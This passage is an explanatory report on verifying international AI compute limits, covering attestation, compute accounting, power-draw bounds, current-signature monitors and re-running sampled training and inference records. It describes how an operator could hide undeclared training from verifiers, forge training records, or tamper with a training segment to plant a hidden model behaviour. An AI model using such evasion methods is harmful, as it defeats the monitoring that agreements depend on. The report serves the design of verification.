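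The signed reports also do not cover how data travels between GPUs. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) divided a B300 server into protected groups of GPUs, and two GPUs in one group exchanged data at 510 gigabytes per second. A customer could verify the GPUs in its own group, but not the software that set up the switches between them or the routes the data took, because the server's operator controlled both. A verifier worried about outside helpers would need to check those routes.

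NVIDIA says that a protected machine typically proves its state only once, at startup, so that state could change between the check and later use. Gloria Z points out that a report also covers only one virtual machine, while the operator may be running another beside it. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, unreported use of 1 percent of the capacity would take about 100 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

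In a dispute between states, the most serious objection to signed reports is that anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, could produce valid reports without the chip. China would therefore have to trust American manufacturers and their government. Gloria Z considers many of the other security flaws fixable and hopes that open chip designs will make the hardware easier to check, but finds no settled answer to the problem of the keys. Signed reports could still be useful as an additional layer, the role *A system overview* gives to hardware keys.

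### Fault or violation?

Any of these checks can fail even when nobody is cheating. Cankaya and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 failures a day, and each could leave an incomplete answer in the record.

An agreement that excused every such failure would lose much of its deterrent effect. *A system overview* adopts a rule from cryptography, under which cheating does not pay if

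chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

If the penalty is ten times the gain, the chance of detection has to exceed 10 percent to deter cheating. If the verifier accepts half of all detected violations as technical faults, that chance has to exceed 20 percent. Treating every mismatch as cheating is also dangerous, and the paper cites the overconfident intelligence about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

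The proposed design separates three kinds of failure. If the operator cannot produce data that matches a recorded hash, it fails the check outright. If the data matches but repeating the calculation gives a different result, an investigation follows, because the operator may have described the work falsely or something may have malfunctioned. If the checking computers disagree with one another, they release no result and the disagreement is investigated.

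Before using the system, the parties would test it to learn which false alarms are common and what causes them. They would also agree on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that must end in a finding of error or malice. A limit on the number of faults would protect both sides, because the verifier could also rig its equipment to fail in ways that leak the operator's secrets one bit at a time.

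A limit like this exposes only a large excess of failures. If a cluster averages 96 independent failures a day, the count typically varies by about ten in either direction by chance, so a few deliberate failures would not stand out. Investigators would have to examine individual cases to find them. *A system overview* leaves open what investigators may demand to see, since that is partly a political question.

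## Accounting for all the computation a cluster could have done

Recording a cluster's traffic shows what entered and left it, but not how much computing its chips did in between. Compute accounting is meant to fill that gap. The verifier estimates the most work the chips could have done over a period and subtracts the work the operator declared. The remainder is an upper limit on hidden work. If it is too small for a forbidden training run, no such run can have taken place on those chips during that period, and the verifier can establish this without testing them every few minutes.

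*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that computing power suits this kind of accounting better than the other ingredients of AI, because high-end AI chips have few uses outside AI and take up a lot of space, while datasets and algorithms take up very little.

### What a small error leaves unexplained

The estimate multiplies four numbers:

operations = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

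Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually achieve. The inputs below are invented.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 |
| Peak speed of each chip | 10¹⁵ operations per second |
| Time | 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds |
| Utilisation | 40% |
| **Total** | **about 10²⁵ operations** |

If the operator declares 10²⁵ operations, the declaration matches the verifier's estimate. But if that estimate could be wrong by 5 percent, about 5 × 10²³ operations could have gone to something else without causing a detectable mismatch.

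That is a small part of the cluster's output but a large amount by the standards of some proposed agreements. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), limits new training runs to 10²⁴ operations and sets lower thresholds for monitoring a run and for further training of an existing model. The next table shows how accurate the estimate for the invented cluster would have to be to detect hidden work of each size.

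| Error in the estimate | Operations left unexplained | Threshold of that size in the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10²² | Monitoring of training runs begins |
| 1% | 10²³ | Limit on further training of existing models |
| 5% | 5 × 10²³ | None (half the limit on new training runs) |
| 10% | 10²⁴ | Limit on new training runs |

The treaty's thresholds are fixed, but the error grows with the size of the cluster and the length of the period. With 100,000 chips, a 1 percent error would leave 10²⁴ operations unexplained every month. An error that always ran in the same direction would also add up from month to month.

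### Chips, speed and hours

Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data centre, but the resulting compute account does not cover chips anywhere else. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) separates completeness (the verifier knows about all the relevant chips) from correctness (the operator uses the known chips as declared). Compute accounting addresses only correctness.

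Parshall studied whether US electricity grid data could help with completeness. The draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100 GPUs, or their equivalent, without registering them. With cooling, 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, about as much as 20 households. Only about 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts, and very few of those use power so steadily. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six typically had an average load above 90 percent of their monthly peak. A group of GPUs with its own meter would therefore stand out.

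Electricity meter readings would not reveal GPUs that share a meter with a much larger business, so inspectors would have to visit possible sites. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios this would take about as many visits as US workplace safety inspectors already make, roughly 30,000 a year.

The verifier also has to establish each chip's peak speed. The manufacturer publishes a figure, but Baker and colleagues point out that it could be colluding with an operator from the same country. They suggest comparing the chips with known ones, or taking some apart and scanning their layers. The peak also depends on how the chip stores numbers, so an agreement would have to state which kind of operation it counts. NVIDIA's A100 can do 19.5 trillion operations per second with 32-bit numbers on its general-purpose units, 312 trillion with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit whole numbers.

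Time is the easiest input to measure. The industry already bills customers by the chip-hour (one chip running for one hour). Baker and colleagues propose electricity meters on the power supply to each server, with cameras and tamper-evident seals to protect them. A meter can easily show whether a server is running, but not how much useful work it does.

### Why utilisation is hard to pin down

According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation can range from below 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the quality of the software. Low utilisation is not suspicious in itself. For example, a chatbot's users want quick replies, so an operator may process only a few requests at a time and leave much of each chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

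During training, chips often save memory by discarding some of the intermediate results they need for adjusting the weights and calculating them again later. This is normal, but it also complicates the accounting, because a chip performs more operations than the training run strictly requires.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, gives an example in which an operator declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations but the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. The declaration may be honest, since it counts each necessary operation only once. But the difference of 5 × 10²⁴ operations is ten times the 5 percent error in the invented cluster, and no one can tell from the totals alone whether the extra operations were repeated work or hidden work.

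### Three ways to balance the account

Baker and colleagues describe three ways of dealing with these uncertainties. The simplest is to count chip-hours and assume that the operator is efficient. The verifier credits the declared work only with the chip-hours that a well-run cluster would have needed:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

The hypothetical cluster has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the verifier assumes 50 percent utilisation but an honest operator achieved only 40 percent, the declared work accounts for 5.8 million chip-hours, and the operator cannot explain the other 1.4 million, a fifth of the total. If the verifier assumes 40 percent but the operator can achieve 50, the declared work appears to account for every chip-hour while 1.4 million are free for other work. At 50 percent utilisation, that is enough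 for 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice the draft treaty's limit on a new training run.

The assumed figure must therefore be close to the best that anyone could achieve, much as the deadline for a timed checksum depends on the fastest program anyone could write. Baker and colleagues would base it on records from similar clusters and on theoretical models of the hardware. They also suggest that the verifier help less efficient operators improve, so that honest ones can meet the standard. Between rival states, that would mean transferring technology, though the gains are limited because training runs commonly reach about 50 percent already.

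Alternatively, the verifier can estimate the number of operations directly from electricity use, by multiplying the energy the chips consumed by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. The verifier then limits how many repeated operations the operator may claim for each necessary one. This suits inference, which normally involves no such repetition, but forbidding repetition in training would make training substantially less efficient.

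The remaining option is to compare physical signatures, such as the pattern of a chip's power use over time. A chip-hour counts as explained only if its signature matches the work declared for it. This assumes the operator could not have done the same work in fewer chip-hours while producing the same signature. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to test that assumption.

All three approaches also assume that the declared work really took place. If some of it was invented, the computation attributed to it could have been used for hidden work. The main proposal for checking this is to re-run samples of the declared work.

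Scher and Thiergart note that some claims do not depend on utilisation. For example, a group of chips whose outside links are too slow for large-scale training cannot be part of a large training run, however efficient it is. An operator could combine such claims with verified declarations until too few unexplained chip-hours remained for a violation.

Finer measurements reduce the error but cost more. A few ordinary electricity meters can cover a whole data centre, but their readings include cooling and other equipment. Measuring each chip separately could mean making millions of devices and installing one between every chip and its power supply. Baker and colleagues conclude that monitoring from outside the chip suits agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared work. They expect such agreements to come early, because the computation needed for a given capability falls over time,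 which makes a small undeclared share more useful.

### How much work a power reading can rule out

Every operation uses energy, so a verifier could try to estimate a cluster's total computation with a power meter. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much computation an operator who is trying to mislead the verifier could hide from this measurement.

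In their model, the verifier has a perfectly accurate meter outside the operator's control and knows that the declared work ran. It does not know how much energy each operation took. That depends on the number format, the values in the calculation, the distance the data travelled within the chip, and the chip's voltage. The operator controls all of these, and the meter records only their combined effect. A job of 100 operations at 2 units of energy each and a job of 200 operations at 1 unit each give the same total.

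The researchers measured the range of energy per operation on an A100 by running matrix multiplications in 60 combinations of number format, data values and memory location. The combination that used the most energy took 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, about 25 times as much as the lowest, which took 0.79. The number format accounted for most of the difference. With the other conditions fixed, it changed the energy by a factor of 13.5, while the data values changed it by a factor of 1.9.

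They express the result as a ratio, β:

β = largest amount of hidden work the meter cannot rule out ÷ the machine's capacity

Capacity here means the number of operations the machine could do at peak speed over the whole period in the declared number format. β can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. On an A100, 8-bit operations run at twice the peak speed of 16-bit ones. If declared 16-bit work takes up half the period, the machine could do as many 8-bit operations in the other half as it could have done 16-bit operations in the whole period, so β could be as high as 1.

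Two limits apply to hidden work, and β is the smaller of them. The work must fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, and its energy must fit within the verifier's uncertainty about the declared work and the machine's overhead. Let *h* be the share of capacity that the declared work uses. The two limits are

time limit = (1 − *h*) × *g*

energy limit = *h* × (*r*₂ − *r*₁)/*c* + *P*/(*c* × *F*)

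where *g* is the speed of the hidden format relative to the declared one, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the lowest and highest energy per declared operation, *c* is the lowest energy per hidden operation, *P* is the uncertainty in overhead power, and *F* is the peak speed in the declared format.

Declared work gives hidden work more cover but leaves it less time, so β is largest where the two limits meet. For an A100 known to have done its declared work in 16-bit form, that happens when *h* is 0.42. The time limit is then 0.58 × 2, or 1.16. Declared operations took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, the cheapest hidden ones took 0.51, and overhead power was uncertain by 41.2 watts. The energy limit is therefore

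0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 41.2/(0.51 × 312) ≈ 0.90 + 0.26 = 1.16

In the worst case, then, the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's capacity.

This figure may overstate the danger, because the calculation sets every uncertain quantity to the value most favourable to the operator, and real hardware may not allow all those values at once. To test what an actual schedule of work could do, Kimpson and colleagues used a second A100 to compare honest runs with runs that used the same total energy but included undeclared work. The undeclared work reached 41 percent of capacity, compared with the formula's maximum of 72 percent for the same level of declared work. The true worst case for this GPU therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

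β falls if the verifier knows more or can justify stronger assumptions. In the table, each row keeps the conditions above it and adds another. The last column applies the A100 fractions to the peak capacity of the invented cluster, 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, purely as an illustration.

| Condition | Highest possible β | Operations in the invented cluster |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier knows the total energy and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
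| The verifier re-runs the declared work to measure its energy use, and knows the chip's original operating conditions | 0.34 | 8.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Each hidden operation uses at least as much energy as in two 8-bit language-model calculations that the researchers measured | 0.071 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| The chip's overhead is that of a GPU already in use, not one that has just been switched on | 0.059 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |

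Even under the strictest conditions, the unexplained work in the invented cluster would exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. Those conditions are also hard to meet. Re-running the declared work helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chip during that work, which affects voltage and so the energy per operation. Otherwise β stays at about 1, and Kimpson and colleagues say nobody has a deployable way to observe the clock. The figure of 0.34 also depends on the verifier's and operator's hardware using almost the same energy per operation. Four A100s agreed to within 2 to 3 percent, but the researchers did not compare different chip models.

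A real data centre would probably be harder to account for. The researchers read the energy from a counter inside the GPU. A separate meter would also register power conversion losses and cooling, which would add uncertainty. The researchers could not set the clock speed, so they did not measure its effect. They also have no formula yet for many chips behind one meter, where the operator can choose how to divide the declared work between chips.

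### Recognising declared work by its current

A meter that samples quickly records how a chip's electricity use changes over time, as well as the total. Gargiulo and Kulp used that pattern to tell training from inference, with a classifier that had learned from examples of both. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart had outlined the idea. An inspector gets temporary access to the operator's code, confirms that the chips are running approved work, and records the pattern of electricity use. After that, the inspector needs only the meter, and checks whether new readings differ from the recording.

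Kimpson clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200 GPU and recorded the current during 23.4 hours of idling, training, inference and non-AI work. The declared work consisted of idling and the two stages of inference, in which a model reads a prompt and then generates a reply. A statistical model trained on recordings of this declared work flagged any five-second stretch that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the stretches that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways.

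Kimpson also ran the system as a continuous monitor, which raised an alarm when it flagged three of five successive overlapping stretches. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. Unlike timed puzzles, the probe uses none of the GPU's capacity.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The alarm occurred during idling, which made up nearly all of that time. The test included less than half an hour of inference, with no false alarms, so the true rate during inference could still be as high as about six an hour. Even at one false alarm per 8.8 hours on each GPU, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would raise more than 1,100 an hour.

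An alarm also shows only that the GPU did something undeclared. The monitor signaled an alarm almost continuously during undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not prove a violation.

### An honest recording of normal work

The monitor is only as reliable as its reference, the recording of declared work that it treats as normal. The operator controls the GPU during that recording, so Kimpson tested what happens when the reference is incomplete or includes training work.

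An incomplete reference is often easy to notice. When Kimpson left idling out entirely, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time that the GPU was idle, which any verifier would have noticed. But some mistakes produced no warning. The monitor uses one part of the reference to learn what declared work looks like and a second part to set the alarm threshold. When idling was only in the second part and prompt reading was in neither, the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarm on declared work.

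The monitor also fails silently if the reference recording includes training, because it then accepts some training as normal. A verifier therefore can't take the absence of alarms as evidence that the monitor works. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording under conditions that prevent the operator from training, and later test the monitor with work that ought to trigger an alarm. The test work has to closely resemble declared work, since a faulty monitor may still catch obvious training.

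The reference also has to cover ordinary variation. Kimpson built references from about four minutes of inference on a single day, and they wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same kind of inference on other days. That experiment used one small model on one GPU. A commercial operator may run many models under constantly changing demand, and its reference would have to cover all of that variation.

### Why both results can be true

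The first study found that electricity use limits hidden work only weakly, but the second found that it exposes nearly all hidden training. The results are compatible because the studies used different information to answer different questions.

β concerns the amount of work, and its calculation uses only the total energy over a period. Very different amounts of computation can use the same total, so a perfect meter would not remove the uncertainty. Kimpson's monitor compares the detailed shape of the current, sampled about 200,000 times a second, with the shape of declared work. Jobs that use equal amounts of energy can still differ in shape. The monitor can therefore report that something undeclared ran, but it does not calculate how many operations were involved.

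The studies also made different assumptions about the operator. The 1.16 figure is a worst case in which the operator can choose any combination of conditions within the measured ranges. The 99.9 percent detection rate was measured against a fixed set of disguises, which Kimpson did not adapt to the monitor. That is an encouraging laboratory result, but it does not establish an upper limit on what a state with skilled engineers could hide. Neither study tested whether the schedule that hid 41 percent of an A100's capacity from an energy meter would also pass a signature check.

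Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), who also calculated β, make the same distinction for whole data centres in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In simulations, they looked for the regular rise and fall in power, about once a second, as GPUs alternate between calculating and exchanging results. Their method detected at least 96 percent of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. They note that measuring the size of a run would still require its total energy, which only weakly limits how much computation the run could have done.

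The most useful measurement therefore depends on the type of agreement. If an operator may run only a short list of approved programs, a signature check addresses the rule directly, since any undeclared work is a reason to investigate. Checking a cap on total computation requires an estimate of that total, and power readings alone give a very imprecise one.

Counting operations inside the chip would avoid the need to estimate them from outside. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a secure device attached to each AI chip that logs its operations. When a chip uses data from other chips, the log adds the operations those chips performed, because they may have contributed to the result. A log covering a million sources would take up about 30 megabytes, according to the proposal.

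A limit based on such a log also needs a rule for when one training run ends and another begins. Otherwise, a developer could declare the stages of a large run as separate smaller runs. In the proposal's example, the chips stop after 10²⁶ operations and wait three months before starting more work, so reaching 10²⁷ operations in stages would take at least 30 months. But the counter would be a trusted device in the prover's possession, and software attestation was meant to make such a device unnecessary.

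## Re-running samples of declared training and inference

Compute accounting is based on the assumption that the declared work really happened. To test this, a separate machine re-runs a random sample of that work and compares its results with the operator's.

1. The operator keeps a record of each job. An inference record contains the input and the output, and a training record contains the data, the settings and a series of checkpoints.
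2. The operator sends the verifier a hash of each record, which commits the operator to its contents.
3. The verifier picks records at random, and the operator has to produce them.
4. A machine that both sides accept checks the records against their hashes, repeats the work and compares the results.

### How many samples are enough

If a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier re-runs *n* of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one false record is

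1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose 1 percent of the records are false. The probability that a sample of 100 contains no false records is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, so the verifier catches the operator 63 percent of the time. With 300 samples, the chance rises to 95 percent. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

The next table applies the formula to the hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips, which does 10²⁵ operations a month. It assumes that every record covers the same amount of computation.

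| Share of false records | Operations they claim to cover | Samples for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10²⁴ (the draft treaty's limit on new training runs) | 29 |
| 1% | 10²³ | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10²² | 2,995 |

In a cluster ten times as large, 10²⁴ operations would be 1 percent of the month's work, so the verifier would need 299 samples to find false records on that scale.

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) compared the formula with experiments on three kinds of small neural network, with up to 500,000 weights. They faked part of each training record and re-ran a sample of ten segments. With 10 percent of the record faked, the formula predicts that at most 35 percent of the forgeries pass, and between 31 and 49 percent did. The 49 percent was mostly bad luck, since the sample contained no fake segment in 21 of the 22 forgeries that passed. With 30 percent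 faked, 2 to 4 percent passed, close to the predicted 3 percent, and with half faked, none did.

Sampling is much less likely to catch rare changes. If a developer tampered with a single segment, for example to plant a hidden behaviour, ten samples would include that segment only 1.5 to 12 percent of the time, depending on the length of the run.

### Training records

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed that a developer hash its training record and then let the verifier choose which steps to check.

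In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) developed a similar method for disputes over who owns a model. A thief may have the finished weights but not the checkpoints that led to them, and they argued that inventing a plausible series of checkpoints would take at least as much work as training. Their verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps and measures how far the result is from the next checkpoint. Rounding makes even honest repetitions differ slightly, so the verifier allows a tolerance. To save work, it re-runs only the steps that produced the largest changes in each pass through the data.

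Other researchers soon forged records that passed this check but took less work to produce than honest training. Some forgeries exploited choices the scheme left to the developer, such as the initial weights and the data.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted the method to rules on AI training, including rules between governments. This is a harder problem, because a state that breaks an agreement has the true record of its own training run and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than on the training. The verifier has an advantage, though, because the operator has to commit to a record before it knows how the verifier will test it. The verifier can therefore develop new tests and keep them secret. Shavit also suggested that the operator commit to the data and settings before training starts, when nobody yet knows what weights they will produce.

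In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed a way to limit the developer's choices. A hash of the whole dataset, combined with a short random number, determines both the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of the data completely changes the order, so a forger can't easily adjust the data to get a chosen result.

Another test takes so little computation that the verifier can apply it to every segment. A language model predicts text better just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. Using 1 percent of the data, the verifier can check whether the model's predictions improve at the checkpoint where they should according to the record. The new tests take about 1.3 percent as much computation as the training run. In experiments with a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, they detected records that joined two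 different runs or contained invented checkpoints.

But the low-compute test can't detect undeclared training data, because the verifier doesn't have that data to test. Re-running can detect it if the sample includes an affected segment, so a modest amount of extra data in a few segments may go unnoticed. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model produces much of its own training data during the run, so the developer can't commit to the data in advance.

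*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a check for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model (train it further) but are not allowed to see its weights. An enclave on the company's servers repeats the work. A large model doesn't fit in the enclave, so the researchers divide the run into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few training steps. The company hashes the values that enter and leave each block. One block's outputs are the next one's inputs, so the hashes link the whole run back to the original model and the customer's data.

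Recording these values slowed training by 18 to 36 percent for a model with 8 billion weights and by 11 to 28 percent for one with 14 billion, depending on block size. Those tests used a simple rule for adjusting the weights. In one configuration, switching to AdamW, a rule more common for language models, increased the smaller model's slowdown from 21 to 33 percent.

In that configuration, a run on 2,048 examples has 128 blocks. If the company skipped half the training steps, checking seven blocks would reveal it 99.3 percent of the time. But the enclave takes about 48 seconds to check each block, so seven take more than five minutes, while unrecorded training on a GPU takes about one minute. Several enclaves could share the work. If the company instead altered a tenth of the weights in a single step, only one block might be false, and a customer who checked half the blocks would find it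 half the time.

### Why honest answers differ

To check inference, the verifier runs the declared model on the recorded input and compares its answer with the recorded one. The two can differ slightly even when the declaration is true, because a GPU stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. With three digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums among many arithmetic units, and a different chip or program may combine the parts in a different order.

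Many methods therefore accept approximate matches. In *TOPLOC* (2025), the operator stores a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values, designed to tolerate small rounding differences. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, less than a thousandth of the space the values would need. In the published tests, the method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the number format, with no false alarms.

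*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a real training run that used this method to check work done on computers around the world that the developers did not control. The run used reinforcement learning, and the outside computers generated the model's attempts at tasks. Checking an attempt took as little as a hundredth of the time needed to generate it. The developers could also check a random sample, paying for valid work and penalising invalid work. An inference check can therefore cover part of reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that the developer used the attempts correctly to adjust the weights.

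A tolerance that scores perfectly on substituted models and prompts may still miss smaller changes. Jin and colleagues calculated the smallest changes to a model's internal values that would alter its answer. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, many of these changes were no larger than ordinary rounding differences, so no tolerance could reliably separate the two. Using 32-bit numbers made the rounding differences 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, which left a clear margin. But 32-bit arithmetic is much slower on a chip like the A100, so using it could be expensive for an operator.

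### Matching every bit

In June 2026 Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed that a verifier can often do without a tolerance. The rounding looks random, but it is usually the predictable result of conditions that the operator can record. Cankaya lists five:

- the GPU model
- the exact weights, in the number format used
- how the operator divided the model among GPUs
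- the versions of all the software, including any custom code
- the batch size, which is the number of requests the GPU processed together, at each step.

Normally only the batch size changes while the system is running, so the operator has to record about one extra number per step. If the GPU processes some prompts while generating answers to others, the operator also has to record each request's stage and length.

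The experiments used two common inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, without modifying them or turning on settings that force repeatable results. One test repeated the same calculation ten times on each of seven NVIDIA products: two versions each of the A100 and H100, plus the A40, H200 and L40S. Each product gave identical results every time. Results also matched between the two A100 versions, and among the two H100 versions and the H200.

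The exceptions came from software that adds partial results in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya found this only in some code for models with weights compressed to whole numbers. For one such model, doing the same calculation with different code made the results repeatable.

A verifier may not have the operator's type of GPU, so Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. In tests on parts of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, it matched the results from the A100, H100, L40 and L40S bit for bit when the GPUs used an open library of matrix routines. It also reproduced a complete pass through the model on an A100. One known gap is that NVIDIA's standard library sometimes handles short inputs on the H100 with proprietary routines that the program does not imitate. With a 100-token input, 38 percent of the values in one part of the model differed from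 the GPU's.

Exact matching reveals changes that an approximate comparison would miss. Cankaya measured how much various false declarations would alter the results and compared these changes with the normal difference between results from an A100 and an H100.

| What the operator misreports | Effect relative to the normal difference between GPUs |
|---|---|
| Method used to compress the weights | 21 to 27 times as large |
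| Method of calculating attention (how the model relates each token to the others) | 5 to 10.5 times as large |
| Batch size | About the same |
| Number of GPUs sharing the model | About the same |

A verifier who re-ran the work on a different GPU and allowed for rounding differences would therefore have trouble noticing that the operator had added undeclared requests to a batch. DiFR, a method Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025, also tolerates these differences. Cankaya writes that such statistical methods can limit how much hidden information leaks through rounding differences but can't stop the leak, whereas an exact match leaves no differences to hide information in.

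The operator doesn't have to slow its chips down, but the verifier has to pay for the re-running. Cankaya considers a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token. Re-running 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each would take three large server processors a full day, and would have a 96 percent chance of catching an operator that misreported 0.1 percent of its records. For 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens each, Cankaya estimates 275 processors, apparently assuming that they run at peak speed. At the 60 percent of peak that Cankaya assumes, the figure would be about 460. Imitating the GPU's rounding multiplies both estimates by at least ten, so the verifier would need roughly 30 to 4,600 processors. A government could afford that, but the upper end is well above the "tens to hundreds" given in the paper's main text.

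The results cover only inference on NVIDIA GPUs. Training involves more calculations that may add numbers in the order they arrive. Repeatable alternatives exist, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports using them, but Cankaya did not test whether a training step can be re-run exactly.

### What else the chips could have run

Re-running doesn't require an estimate of the fastest possible way to cheat, as a timed checksum does. The verifier can take weeks to repeat a calculation, and network delay doesn't affect the result. But re-running checks only the work the operator chose to declare, whereas a timed test can leave the chip no room for other work. Shavit points out that publishing hashed training records would not prove that a company hadn't trained other models.

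Exact matching offers a partial exception, because undeclared requests in a batch can change the rounding of the declared ones. But in Cankaya's tests, batch size stopped affecting how the GPU processed prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek has built software whose results never depend on batch size. This makes re-running simpler, since the operator no longer has to record the batch size, but it removes the trace of undeclared requests. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software that preserves the trace. Even then, the trace would not reveal a separate program that ran before or after the declared work.

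A verifier therefore has to combine re-running with a limit on spare capacity. In the invented cluster, 299 matching samples would give the verifier good reason to believe that less than 1 percent of the declared work, or 10²³ operations, was false. But even the strictest limit that Kimpson and colleagues derived from power readings would leave room for about 15 times that many undeclared operations, and more samples would not reduce that number.

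Shavit proposed a different way to find undeclared training. At random moments, each chip's built-in software would copy the model weights in its memory and store a hash of them. The operator would then have to produce a training record that explained each copy. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips for tampering with this software. For an operator with 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculated that about 770 inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of detecting a training run of 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end. The plan relies on trusted features inside the chips and on a complete list of the operator's chips.

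### Where deadlines still matter

Re-running depends more on the order of events than on their speed. The operator has to commit to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will check, and the storage required makes this harder for training. Nguyen and colleagues designed their system to reveal some of the verifier's choices after each pass through the data so that the developer could delete the other checkpoints, which reduced the storage needed by a factor of 5 to 17. But a developer who has seen all ten choices knows that the rest of the run will go unchecked. The detection formula holds only if the choices stay hidden until the developer has committed to its records of the entire run, so the developer has to keep all the checkpoints until then.

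Jin and colleagues also prefer that the customer wait until training is over before checking. If the customer starts earlier, the company can see when the enclave is active and may learn how often the customer checks and which blocks the customer tends to choose.

A commitment should also follow soon after the work, because an exact match can't show when a GPU produced an answer. The time the verifier received the hash at least shows that the answer existed by then. For inference, a short delay also makes cheating harder, because finding a change small enough to hide within a tolerance takes a long calculation, and a company that has to answer customers immediately rarely has time for it. Jin and colleagues treat this as a practical obstacle to cheating but still recommend at least 32-bit precision for inference checks.
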